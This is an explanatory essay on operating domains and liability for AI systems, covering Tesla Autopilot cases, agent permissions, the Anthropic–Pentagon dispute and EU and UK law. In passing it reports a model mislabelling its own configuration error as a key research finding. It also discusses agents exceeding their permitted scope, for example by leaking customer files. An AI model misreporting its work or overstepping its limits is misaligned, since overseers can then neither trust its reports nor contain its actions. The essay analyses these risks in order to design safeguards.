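Tesla's argument also depends on drivers knowing where the system is weak, and ordinary driving is a poor way to find out. If a truck pulls out dangerously on one commute in 1,000, someone who commutes 250 times a year has a 78% chance of not seeing it happen in the first year. Each uneventful trip looks like evidence that Autopilot can handle the road, although it has not yet encountered the situation that makes the road unsuitable. Drivers may even infer from Autopilot switching on there that Tesla approves of using it there, particularly since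 the software did enforce other conditions, such as wearing a seat belt.

Tesla responded to misuse mainly by improving its warnings. In December 2023, it recalled about two million cars to make the warnings more effective and reduce confusion about which mode the car was in. When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether this remedy worked. More frequent warnings can help with long lapses of attention, but they could hardly have prevented the crash at Delray Beach. European rules on lane-keeping systems require a first visual warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel, which is about twice as long as that driver had before the crash.

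There is little direct evidence on how much enforcing a limit helps, but the NTSB cites data on drivers' phone use from an employers' road safety group. Companies that banned drivers from using phones had fewer crashes than those that didn't, and companies that also used technology to disable the phones had considerably fewer still. Companies that disable phones may also be more careful in other ways. Letting users choose whether to apply a limit seems to achieve less. Apple introduced a setting in 2017 that silences an iPhone while its owner drives, but a survey found that only about one owner in five had set it to switch on automatically.

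Enforcement has the fewest drawbacks when the system can check the condition before it starts. A driver on a highway with cross traffic is already driving, so blocking Autopilot there removes some convenience but creates no new danger. If Autopilot is on when a freeway ends, the car has to give notice and hand over safely, as it would at any other boundary. Drivers may also tolerate more enforcement than makers expect. In the IIHS survey, a slim majority of drivers who had been locked out of their systems found it irritating, but most respondents agreed that lockouts would make them feel safer once someone had explained the purpose.

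For cross traffic, the case for enforcement is much stronger than the case for leaving the choice to drivers, because the car could identify the road, Autopilot could not reliably detect the hazard, and drivers had little chance to learn about it safely. The case for enforcement is weaker for conditions that the product can't detect. The maker of IDx-DR could program it to reject photographs from any camera except the approved one. But the FDA also advised against using it in pregnancy, which the system can't be expected to recognise from a picture of the retina, so someone at the clinic has to know about that limit and ask the patient.

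## Restricting general-purpose models and agents

IDx-DR does one job on one kind of photograph, so its maker could specify its operating domain. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text, and people can put almost any office job into text. Requests for a limerick and for a drug dose arrive in the same format. The training data don't mark a boundary either, because they include much of what people have published on every subject. The model can also get a question wrong even when the text looks ordinary.

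### A domain for each use

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, a position paper from the security firm Trail of Bits, proposes defining a domain for each use of a model. Risk combines how likely a hazard is with how bad it would be, and both depend on where the model's output is used. Leaving one sentence out of a summary is harmless in a book club, but could kill a patient if a hospital relies on the summary for the patient's allergies. Without a defined use, an assessor has to consider every possible one, which Khlaaf calls "intractable". She points out that aviation authorities approve a particular type of aircraft against particular requirements, and that no procedure exists for approving vehicles in general.

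She therefore wants a separate assessment for each intended use. The assessor works through five categories: the application, the people involved, the part of the system where a hazard arises, legally protected characteristics such as age or race, and assets such as money and data. Each hazard gets a severity from 1 (worst) to 4 and a frequency from A (most frequent) to E. The team then adds safeguards and rates the hazard again, repeating both steps until no unacceptable risk remains.

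One of Khlaaf's sample entries concerns a model that detects skin cancer. The application is human health, the fault lies in the training data, and the protected characteristic is race. The data represent some groups poorly, so the model is more likely to miss cancers on darker skin. Khlaaf rates this 2B, meaning critical and probable.

For a single application, taking one main entry from each of the other four categories gives 6,384 combinations, so the assessor still has to judge which ones matter. The categories also don't set operating limits the way a car's domain does. "Human health" doesn't specify whether a fitness app may answer a question about chest pain, and the entries for race or money describe who or what might suffer, not when the system may run. Khlaaf leaves the estimation of likelihoods to other research, so the B in 2B is a judgement. Her scheme is better for finding hazards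 than for deciding what a monitor should reject. But her main point doesn't depend on the scheme. Showing that a model writes good letters is poor evidence that it can summarise medical records.

### The case for leaving the domain open

People pay for a general model partly because they can't say in advance what they will use it for. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking a new Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a games console, and to recreate a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model wrote six games for the keyboard and built a website covering the 35 major works on Auden's list. A maker would be unlikely to list either job as an intended use, so a rule that allowed only listed uses would have stopped both, although neither could have done much harm.

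Lists also go out of date. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested leading models on regular work at their research group, Epoch AI. They dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Claude Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart in one try. Suppose a company has 40 uses for a model and one team that takes two weeks to assess each. The team will need 80 weeks, and by then the supplier will probably have replaced the model several times.

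These arguments are strongest where mistakes do little harm and are easy to see. Someone who asks for ten ideas for a shoe can ignore the bad ones, so a formal assessment would take more effort than it saved. Where mistakes can do serious harm, fast change is also a reason for caution, because a new version may fail at something the old one did well, as Waymo's did with school buses. The case for an open domain also depends on users noticing when a task is beyond the model's abilities.

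### The consultant experiment

Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested how well skilled people do this. The journal article appeared in March 2026, but the experiment used the April 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4. The "jagged frontier" is the edge of the model's competence region. It is jagged because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of it.

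The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After a first task without AI, they were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus a short course in using it. About half of them developed a new shoe for a neglected market, in 18 steps that included brainstorming, dividing up the market and writing a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps and worked 25.1% faster on average, and graders scored their answers about a third higher.

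The other half wrote to a chief executive about which of the company's brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong answer if a consultant just pasted in the material. The spreadsheet looked complete, but remarks in the interview notes changed what the figures meant.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe task: quality out of 10 | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
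| Brand task: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand task: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand task: quality of argument out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the brand task, the consultants with GPT-4 were right less often than those without it, by an average of 19 percentage points. Those who had taken the course did worst, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance. The graders scored the arguments without knowing the right answer, and they preferred the GPT-4 users' memos even among those that recommended the wrong brand. A chief executive who judged the memos by their arguments would therefore have had more reason to trust the group that was wrong more often.

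Dell'Acqua told Somers, in *How generative AI can boost highly skilled workers’ productivity*, that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The shorter working times fit this explanation, but the consultants could also have read GPT-4's argument carefully and found it convincing.

The experiment can't show how often such tasks come up in a consultant's week, because the researchers designed this one so that GPT-4 would fail. But it does show that experienced people working in their own field can miss when a task is beyond the model. A written description of the model's domain might not have helped them much. "Segment the footwear market" was inside the frontier and "choose a brand to invest in" was outside, but the wording doesn't indicate which is which. Dell'Acqua and colleagues had to test both sets of tasks several times to be sure which side of the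 frontier each was on.

### Uneven ability in 2026

GPT-4 is outdated, and its failure on the brand task is not evidence about whether current models' abilities are still uneven. In October 2026, Hong and colleagues graded models by the standards they apply to Epoch's staff. The best, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying, so 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

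In November, Hong (2026) published newer results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so a buyer can't use the index to decide which jobs to hand over. None of the six models tested met the staff standard on any task. If the two rounds of grading are comparable, the gap between Fable 5.1's score and Fable 5.2's supports the argument that abilities change quickly.

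Mollick, who was also a researcher on the consultant experiment, thinks the unevenness is now of a different kind. He writes that it is no longer about simple errors or hallucinations (confident false statements). He found no major errors when he checked the Auden website, but the first version was dull and a later one childish. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but identified none of them unprompted.

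If he is right, a list of permitted subjects is a poor way to describe a current model's domain. It might be better to permit tasks whose results somebody can easily check. Writing a program that has to pass a set of tests would qualify, whatever the program is about. Advising a company on which brand to buy would not, because the company only finds out years later whether the advice was good.

A model's behaviour when it doesn't know a fact matters too, because it can either guess or decline to answer. Suppose two models each know the answers to 600 questions out of 1,000. One guesses wrongly on 60% of the rest and the other on 5%:

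| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on 60% | 600 | 240 | 160 | 29% |
| Guesses on 5% | 600 | 20 | 380 | 3% |

Real models also differ in how much they know, and a model that knew very little could avoid errors by declining nearly everything. Still, a model that abstains when it doesn't know the answer shows users where its knowledge ends when they need to know, without anyone having to list its limits. A company that wants to keep a model within its competence can start by choosing one that abstains in these cases.

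### Narrow products

A company can also build a product with a limited domain around a general-purpose model. Suppose an airline uses such a model to help passengers change their bookings. The easiest restriction is to instruct the model to discuss only bookings, but this only states the limit, and the model may not follow it. The airline can add a filter that rejects other subjects, but the filter is usually a learned model too and makes its own mistakes.

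A stricter design doesn't let the model write its own replies. The model reads the passenger's message and picks one of 30 actions, such as "move to a later flight" or "pass to a member of staff". Ordinary software then checks the fare rules and carries out the action. A passenger who asks for medical advice can't get any, because the product has no way to display it. The model may still choose the wrong flight, so the airline has to test how often that happens, but it is testing only one job with 30 possible outputs. The drawback is that a passenger with an unusual problem has to wait for a person.

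Products can also restrict how people use an answer. Katherine Kellogg, another researcher in the consultant experiment, suggested to Somers that developers design interfaces that make people less likely to accept a wrong answer that seems credible. For the brand task, the software might have required consultants to enter the interview remarks that supported a recommendation, and any that went against it, before submitting it.

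### Permissions for agents

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop, in which it chooses an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing software. A person usually decides whether to act on a chatbot's answer, whereas an agent may make a wrong change to a customer's record before anyone can check it.

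An agent acts through tools, so an ordinary program can check each action against a list of permissions before allowing it. It is easy to list which files an agent may open, even though it is hard to define which texts its model understands. The engineer can therefore restrict the agent's actions without knowing where the model is competent.

Suppose a company has an agent that pays suppliers. The agent may read invoices but not payroll files. It may pay only accounts on an approved list, up to €500 at a time and €3,000 a day, and a person has to approve anything larger. If the agent goes wrong on a Saturday morning and nobody notices until Monday, the company can lose at most €6,000 over the weekend. The company needs both spending limits, because with only the limit on single payments, the agent could make 1,000 payments of €499 and lose €499,000.

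This guarantee resembles the one in the Simplex architecture, where a simple program limits the damage whatever the learned controller does. It also requires that the agent cannot change the program that checks it. The guarantee limits how large each mistake can be, but not how many mistakes the agent makes. For example, an agent could pay a forged €480 invoice in an approved supplier's name without exceeding its permissions.

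Permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous in combination, just as separate limits on distance and height allow aircraft on impossible approach paths. An agent that may read customers' files and send email can send those files to a stranger. A company using such an agent needs a rule that links the two permissions, for example that the agent can't email anyone outside the company once it has opened a customer's file.

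Asking a person to approve each risky action works when there are few such actions. When Mollick told Fable to start a business, it asked before sending public-records requests to local governments, and he told it to build only a demonstration. Someone who receives 200 approval requests a day, nearly all for harmless actions, will soon approve them without reading, and the company's approval step will no longer work as a check.

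### How well agents keep to their scope

The evidence on whether agents respect their limits comes largely from the companies that make them. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and other leading models on computer tasks chosen to provoke bad behaviour, and reports that Astra caused the fewest harmful outcomes. For a fair comparison, it gave every model the same basic software, without the automatic review and confirmation rules that its own products normally add. Astra did better still with additional safeguards. OpenAI also reports that Astra is more likely to respect limits that users set or that the context implies.

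A ranking can help a buyer choose between models, but it doesn't show how often an agent will leave its scope in ordinary work. Tasks picked to cause trouble should overstate that rate, unless the company's own work contains traps that the testers didn't think of. By the 3/n rule, to show that its agent oversteps in fewer than one task in 10,000, a company needs 30,000 varied and independent tasks without a single overstep. According to OpenAI, Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on one test of computer use. At that pace, 100 copies running in parallel would finish 30,000 tasks in a little over eight days, much faster than a fleet of test cars could collect such evidence. The harder part is building 30,000 realistic tasks and recognising every overstep, including the ones nobody expected.

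An agent with internet access could also do harm outside the company, for example by breaking into a system whose owner never agreed to take part. A spending limit can't prevent that. Permissions are especially hard to write for the open internet, because allowing an agent to contact websites lets it both read a bus timetable and try passwords on a login page. A list of allowed sites is much safer, but it prevents an agent doing research from following links to unlisted sites. Complete records of what an agent sends out would not stop a break-in, but they could help the company discover it and warn the system's owner sooner.

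### Usage policies

A usage policy states which uses the maker forbids. It doesn't block those uses, so the maker has to rely on users to obey it, or monitor them and close the accounts of those who don't. But a policy can cover uses that no software could recognise. If someone asks a model to match a list of names with home addresses, the text of the request may be the same whether a charity is sending out invitations or a secret police force is planning arrests.

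Makers can also partly enforce the policy by training a model to refuse forbidden uses. This possibility became important in 2026, when Anthropic and the US Defense Department disagreed over how the department could use Claude.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company had loosened its usual terms for national security work but kept two bans, on "lethal autonomous warfare" and on "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), based on the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon in January 2026 to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief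 executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on 26 February.

On 3 March, Hegseth declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. Amodei refused over concerns that the military could use it for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. The department also feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design", as Judge Gregory Katsas put it, to stop it doing work that the department considered authorised and necessary. A model designed to refuse such work would enforce a limit that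 a contract only states. Federal investigators criticised Tesla after the crashes in Florida for not building its limits into the product, whereas the department treated the chance that Anthropic might do so as a reason to exclude it.

The two bans need different defences. A maker can defend the ban on autonomous weapons by pointing to how it tested the model. If those tests didn't include choosing targets without a person, nobody has evidence that the model can do it. That argument would no longer hold if a later model passed suitable tests, but a ban in a contract would stay until somebody renegotiated it. The maker has to defend the ban on surveillance by objecting to the surveillance itself, because a model that is better at sorting through Americans' messages is more dangerous for that purpose.

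The department also has a serious case. It knows its operations far better than a software company does, it answers to Congress and the courts, and it can test a weapon before using it. A commander can't plan around a system whose supplier might withdraw a function during a war.

The phrase "all lawful uses" limits the department to what the law permits, but it doesn't specify where Claude works reliably, as a domain in the engineering sense would. The department could hold a contract for every lawful use and still follow its own 2020 principles by defining and testing a narrow domain for each system it puts into service. Doing so would answer the objection about competence, but not the one about surveillance.

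The department relied on two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two places. In August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, holding that the department had punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to reports, neither ruling depended on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.

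Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile, the September ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems.

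## Who answers for harm inside and outside the domain

Anthropic and the Defense Department disagreed about who may limit a system's use. After a system hurts someone, its limits also affect who has to pay and whom prosecutors can charge. The simplest rule holds the maker responsible for harm inside the stated domain and the user responsible for harm outside it.

### Testing the simple rule

The rule's strength is that each party answers for what it controls. The maker of the runway system chose the training images and ran the tests. An airline can't inspect the model, so it can do little to prevent a false runway report in clear daylight. But the airline does decide whether to use the system on night flights against the manual's instructions. The rule also discourages a maker from claiming more than its tests support, because every condition the maker adds to the domain adds to the harm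 it may have to pay for.

A maker can also escape liability by stating a narrow domain in its documentation while selling the system for broad use. Suppose a carmaker's manual limits a steering system to freeways, but its advertisements show the system on country roads and the software lets drivers switch it on anywhere. Crashes off the freeway cost €30 million a year. A software lock would prevent all of them and cost the company €6 million a year, mostly in lost sales. Under the simple rule, the drivers bear the whole €30 million, though they can't change the software. The company pays nothing for these crashes, so it would lose €6 million a year by installing the lock. If it had to pay a third of the damage, the lock would save it €10 million a year, more than the lock costs.

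A breach of the boundary may also have nothing to do with the accident. Suppose the airline uses the runway system at night and a faulty camera causes it to detect a runway that isn't there, as it would have at noon. The simple rule would excuse the maker for the faulty camera because the system was used at night. It makes more sense to shift responsibility to the user only when the accident is the kind the limit was meant to prevent.

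Users can also leave a domain without choosing to, as when a pilot flies into haze. A fairer version of the rule would hold users responsible for leaving the domain only if they could know the limit, recognise that they were crossing it and do something about it. Recent laws come closer to this version than to the simple one.

### Britain's protection for the person in the driving seat

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes the domain part of a car's permission to drive itself. A vehicle passes the Act's "self-driving test" for particular locations and circumstances, which the government must specify in the authorisation. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must take general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass that test.

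While the system drives, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and commits no offence if the car drives illegally, for example by running a red light. The user must still be fit and qualified to drive. The protection normally ends if the car demands that the user take over and the time allowed runs out. But the car must be able to deal safely with a user who doesn't respond, and if it fails to do so, the user stays protected from charges over the result.

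The Act departs from the simple rule when the car is outside the domain. The user then loses protection only if the user, or someone else with the user's knowledge, deliberately interfered with the car's equipment to make the system run there. If a software error lets the system keep driving outside its authorised area, the user keeps the same protection from prosecution. The company therefore has a strong reason to enforce the limit. The Act also protects users who could not reasonably have known that the government had narrowed the domain after the car was sold.

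All this concerns criminal law. Compensation comes under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) describes as the other pillar of the British system. If a car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the victims and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. Someone who negligently lets the car start driving itself in unsuitable conditions can't claim from the insurer if that negligence wholly caused the accident, but a pedestrian hurt in the same accident still can.

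Drivers of level 2 cars get no such protection, because they remain responsible for the driving. A buyer who mistakes driver assistance for self-driving could therefore face prosecution for the car's mistakes. The British government is trying to prevent this confusion by regulating marketing. From 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), companies may market a vehicle using any of eight terms, including "self-driving" and "driverless", only if the government has listed or authorised it as able to drive itself. "Autopilot" is not one of the eight, but an advertisement for Autopilot could still break the law, because a separate offence covers any business communication likely to mislead users into thinking that an unauthorised car can drive itself.

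The protections for users will take longer. The law firm CMS reports that the government expects to implement the Act fully, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles, in the second half of 2027.

### Product liability in the European Union

In the European Union, a person injured by a defective product can claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends this rule to software, including AI. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

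Under the EU's product liability directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product and how people could foreseeably use it, so a limit stated in the manual is only part of the evidence. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration, and warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person.

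A carmaker that knows drivers stop paying attention while using its driving system on country roads can't defend itself simply by pointing out that the manual limits the system to freeways. It could still argue that a particular misuse was unreasonable, for example if a driver had covered the camera that checks whether he is watching the road.

The claimant normally has to prove the defect and show that it caused the harm, which is hard when nobody can trace an error to a line of code. Under the directive, courts must therefore presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that what is to be presumed is likely. The maker can then try to disprove it. Courts must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. A precise domain could help a claimant. If the runway system failed in clear daylight,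 the maker's document would show that it was supposed to work in those conditions.

The maker can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. This defence might cover a failure that no known test could have revealed, but it would not protect a maker that never tested the hour after sunrise, because the standard is what was discoverable rather than what the maker knew. If the maker can still update the software, it also remains liable for defects that its updates introduce and for failing to supply updates needed for safety.

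The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It does not by itself compensate people for discrimination or purely financial loss, so a job applicant rejected by a biased system would have to claim under another law.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong and leaves compensation to other laws. Many of these duties depend on the system's intended purpose. The definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* includes the "specific context and conditions of use", and takes these from "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as from the instructions and technical documents. A maker that describes a narrow purpose in the manual and a broader one in its advertisements must therefore prepare the system for the broader one.

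The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. *Article 13*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires makers to design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and "use it appropriately". The instructions must describe the system's limits and the risks of foreseeable misuse, and the organisations must follow those instructions.

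A user that changes an AI system's purpose can take on the maker's duties. CEE Legal Matters gives the example of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. If Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot and someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway, the company may count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet the testing and documentation requirements. A lawyer quoted in the magazine calls this a potential "massive time bomb", because a company might become a provider without realising it.

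The July 2026 amendments, included in the European Commission's *Article 25*, require the original maker to tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes. The maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption is fair to a maker that never wanted its system used that way. But the company screening CVs has gone beyond the intended purpose, so it needs the list of failure modes more than an ordinary customer, and Microsoft's ban could mean that it never gets one.

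The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the listed uses, which include employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Once the duties apply, a breach could also help injured people claim compensation, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the harm they suffered.

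### Accepting liability in medicine

The maker of the retinal system IDx-DR voluntarily accepted something close to the simple rule. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and two colleagues argued that a company whose system makes a diagnosis on its own should accept liability for harm from that diagnosis if the clinic used the system properly and within its label. Abràmoff's company carries malpractice insurance to cover this liability. The American Medical Association adopted a similar policy in 2019.

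The arrangement makes sense because IDx-DR gives a family doctor an answer about a retinal photograph that the doctor may not be able to read. A careful doctor who had to answer for the system's mistakes would send every patient to a specialist anyway, which would make the system pointless. If a tool only advises a specialist, who can check the result, its maker can argue that the specialist made the decision. The maker can then end up with little liability even inside the domain, much as the maker of a level 2 car can argue that the driver was responsible.

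Even with a promise this clear, people can still dispute what counts as a failure. In the trial behind its authorisation, IDx-DR missed about 13% of the people who had the disease. If a clinic tests 1,000 patients and 50 have the disease, the system will miss about six of them while working as well as the regulator expected. A court might therefore find no defect. A company that accepts liability for wrong diagnoses would still have to pay the patients harmed by them, and it could spread the cost over the price of every test.

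American doctors may lawfully use a device outside its label (off-label use). To decide whether doing so was careless, courts generally ask whether a competent doctor would have done the same. In some fields off-label treatment is routine because nobody has tested a better option on the patients concerned. The FDA mostly lets doctors decide when to use a device off-label, but it restricts how makers promote their devices. Like the European lawmakers, it can treat a company's sales claims as evidence of what the device is for.

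Suppose a clinic uses IDx-DR to test a woman of 20, two years below the minimum age, and the system misses her disease. She would probably claim against the clinic first, since it ignored the label. But the clinic might show that her retina looked just like those of older patients and that the system would have missed the disease at any age. The maker's promise still wouldn't cover her because of her age, even though her age didn't cause the error.

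### Benavides v. Tesla

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to divide responsibility for a death in a crash outside a driving system's stated domain. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

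The road had a stop sign, so it was not the kind of limited-access highway for which Tesla's manual recommended the steering function. By the simple rule, McGee alone would have had to answer for the crash. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla over the design of the car and its warnings. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which supports Tesla, lists three features that they said the car should have had:

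- geofencing, a software limit based on location, to keep Autopilot off roads like this one;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane.

The first of these is what US crash investigators had recommended to Tesla in 2017.

In August 2025, the jury assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensation of $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. The $42.6 million in compensation is Tesla's share of about $129 million in total losses, because in Florida each party generally pays only for its own share.

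The EU directive would divide the same loss differently. Under it, a maker's liability to a bystander doesn't fall because a driver was also at fault. Leaving out the punitive damages, the bystanders could have claimed:

| Rule | From Tesla | From the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, outside the domain | Nothing | $129 million |
| Florida verdict | $42.6 million | $86.4 million |
| EU directive, if the car was defective | Up to $129 million | Depends on national law |

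Under the directive, Tesla might then have recovered part of the money from McGee. But if he couldn't pay, Tesla, not the victims, would have borne the loss. If McGee himself had been hurt, a court could have reduced his claim because of his fault.

### Did the accelerator settle the matter?

Tesla replied that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system. This is a strong answer to the claim about braking, because drivers need to be able to override a car that brakes by mistake. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce points out that braking for objects outside the lane could cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. Tesla had also warned that Autopilot would not prevent a crash in these circumstances.

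It is a weaker answer to the claim about geofencing. A lock would have kept Autopilot off before McGee dropped his phone. He would have known he was doing all the steering, and he might have slowed down or left the phone on the floor. He might have reached for it anyway, as drivers of ordinary cars do. The jury's percentages don't show how much any one missing feature influenced the jurors, so the verdict is not a clear ruling that makers have to enforce their domains.

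The brief also argues that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight, because none of the three features was standard then. That is true of the industry as a whole, but Tesla didn't need hindsight to know that it could limit Autopilot by location. Cadillac had introduced Super Cruise in 2017 with both a camera that monitored the driver and a restriction to mapped freeways, and the crash investigators had made their recommendation the same year.

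The brief's best argument is that the verdict gives carmakers a reason to leave driver assistance out. Nobody claimed that a car without it needed geofencing, so Tesla could have avoided this liability by omitting Autopilot. If driver assistance saves lives, a verdict that pushes it off the market will lead to more deaths. But Tesla could also have kept Autopilot and restricted it to suitable roads. The verdict does more harm to innovation if a company can't tell in advance which safeguards would satisfy a jury. A written operating domain could reduce that uncertainty if courts treated a company's enforcement of it as strong evidence of reasonable care.

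### The appeal

In August 2025, Tesla asked the trial court to throw out the verdict (Fortune, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla had also objected that the jurors heard Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. According to Electrek (2026), which agreed with the judge, Tesla had used such claims to sell the feature for years and had turned down a chance to settle for $60 million.

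Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia joined business groups in supporting the company. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the states want the court to reverse the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. For Tesla, that would be about $128 million, based on its $42.6 million share of the compensation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed the case as pending in August.

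The punitive damages look more vulnerable than the rest. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects that the jury found the driver "primarily responsible". This objection is weak by itself, because a company can be reckless and still cause less than half of the harm. But Florida sets a high standard for recklessness in product cases. Its supreme court has required a disregard for life "equivalent to manslaughter". In 2025, a Florida appeals court refused to let the family of Jeremy Banner, the driver killed at Delray Beach, seek punitive damages from Tesla, although that crash also happened with Autopilot on a road outside the types Tesla specified. Federal judges usually have to follow such rulings when they apply state law.

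Even if Tesla wins, written limits may not protect it where it has marketed the system for wider use. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine on a California freeway, killing the car's driver and badly injuring his brother. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that a judge let the plaintiffs pursue claims that Tesla had misled buyers through Musk's statements and the name "Autopilot". Tesla settled on confidential terms before a jury heard the case. Tesla had recommended Autopilot for freeways, so the simple rule would have held Tesla responsible. But the conditions of use also required an attentive driver, which let Tesla hold the driver responsible on every kind of road.

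### The responsibility gap

In the Tesla cases, the driver could at least have acted differently. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that learning machines will sometimes cause harm that nobody can fairly be held responsible for. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could predict and control what it would do. Neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict its behaviour. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

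One reply is that a maker can be responsible for a risk without predicting each failure. A brewer who sells 10,000 bottles, knowing that about one will burst, doesn't know which customer will get hurt but has still chosen to expose them all. Similarly, a maker who releases a runway system knowing that it fails on one landing in 10,000 has chosen to accept that rate. A maker who lets the system run in fog without ever testing it there has made a worse choice, because theofailure rate in fog is unknown.

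This reply works best for a model that the maker tests and then leaves unchanged. Matthias was most concerned with machines that keep learning in use, whose failure rate may later differ from the rate found in testing. But the maker also decides whether to sell a machine that can change like this. The European Union takes this view in the preamble to its directive, which holds manufacturers liable for harm from products designed with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour".

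Liability without fault closes the gap in compensation, but it may leave nobody to blame. John Danaher calls this a "retribution gap" in his 2016 paper *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. After a serious accident, people want to punish someone, but they can't meaningfully punish the machine, and its makers may not deserve punishment. Danaher warns that people may then pick a scapegoat.

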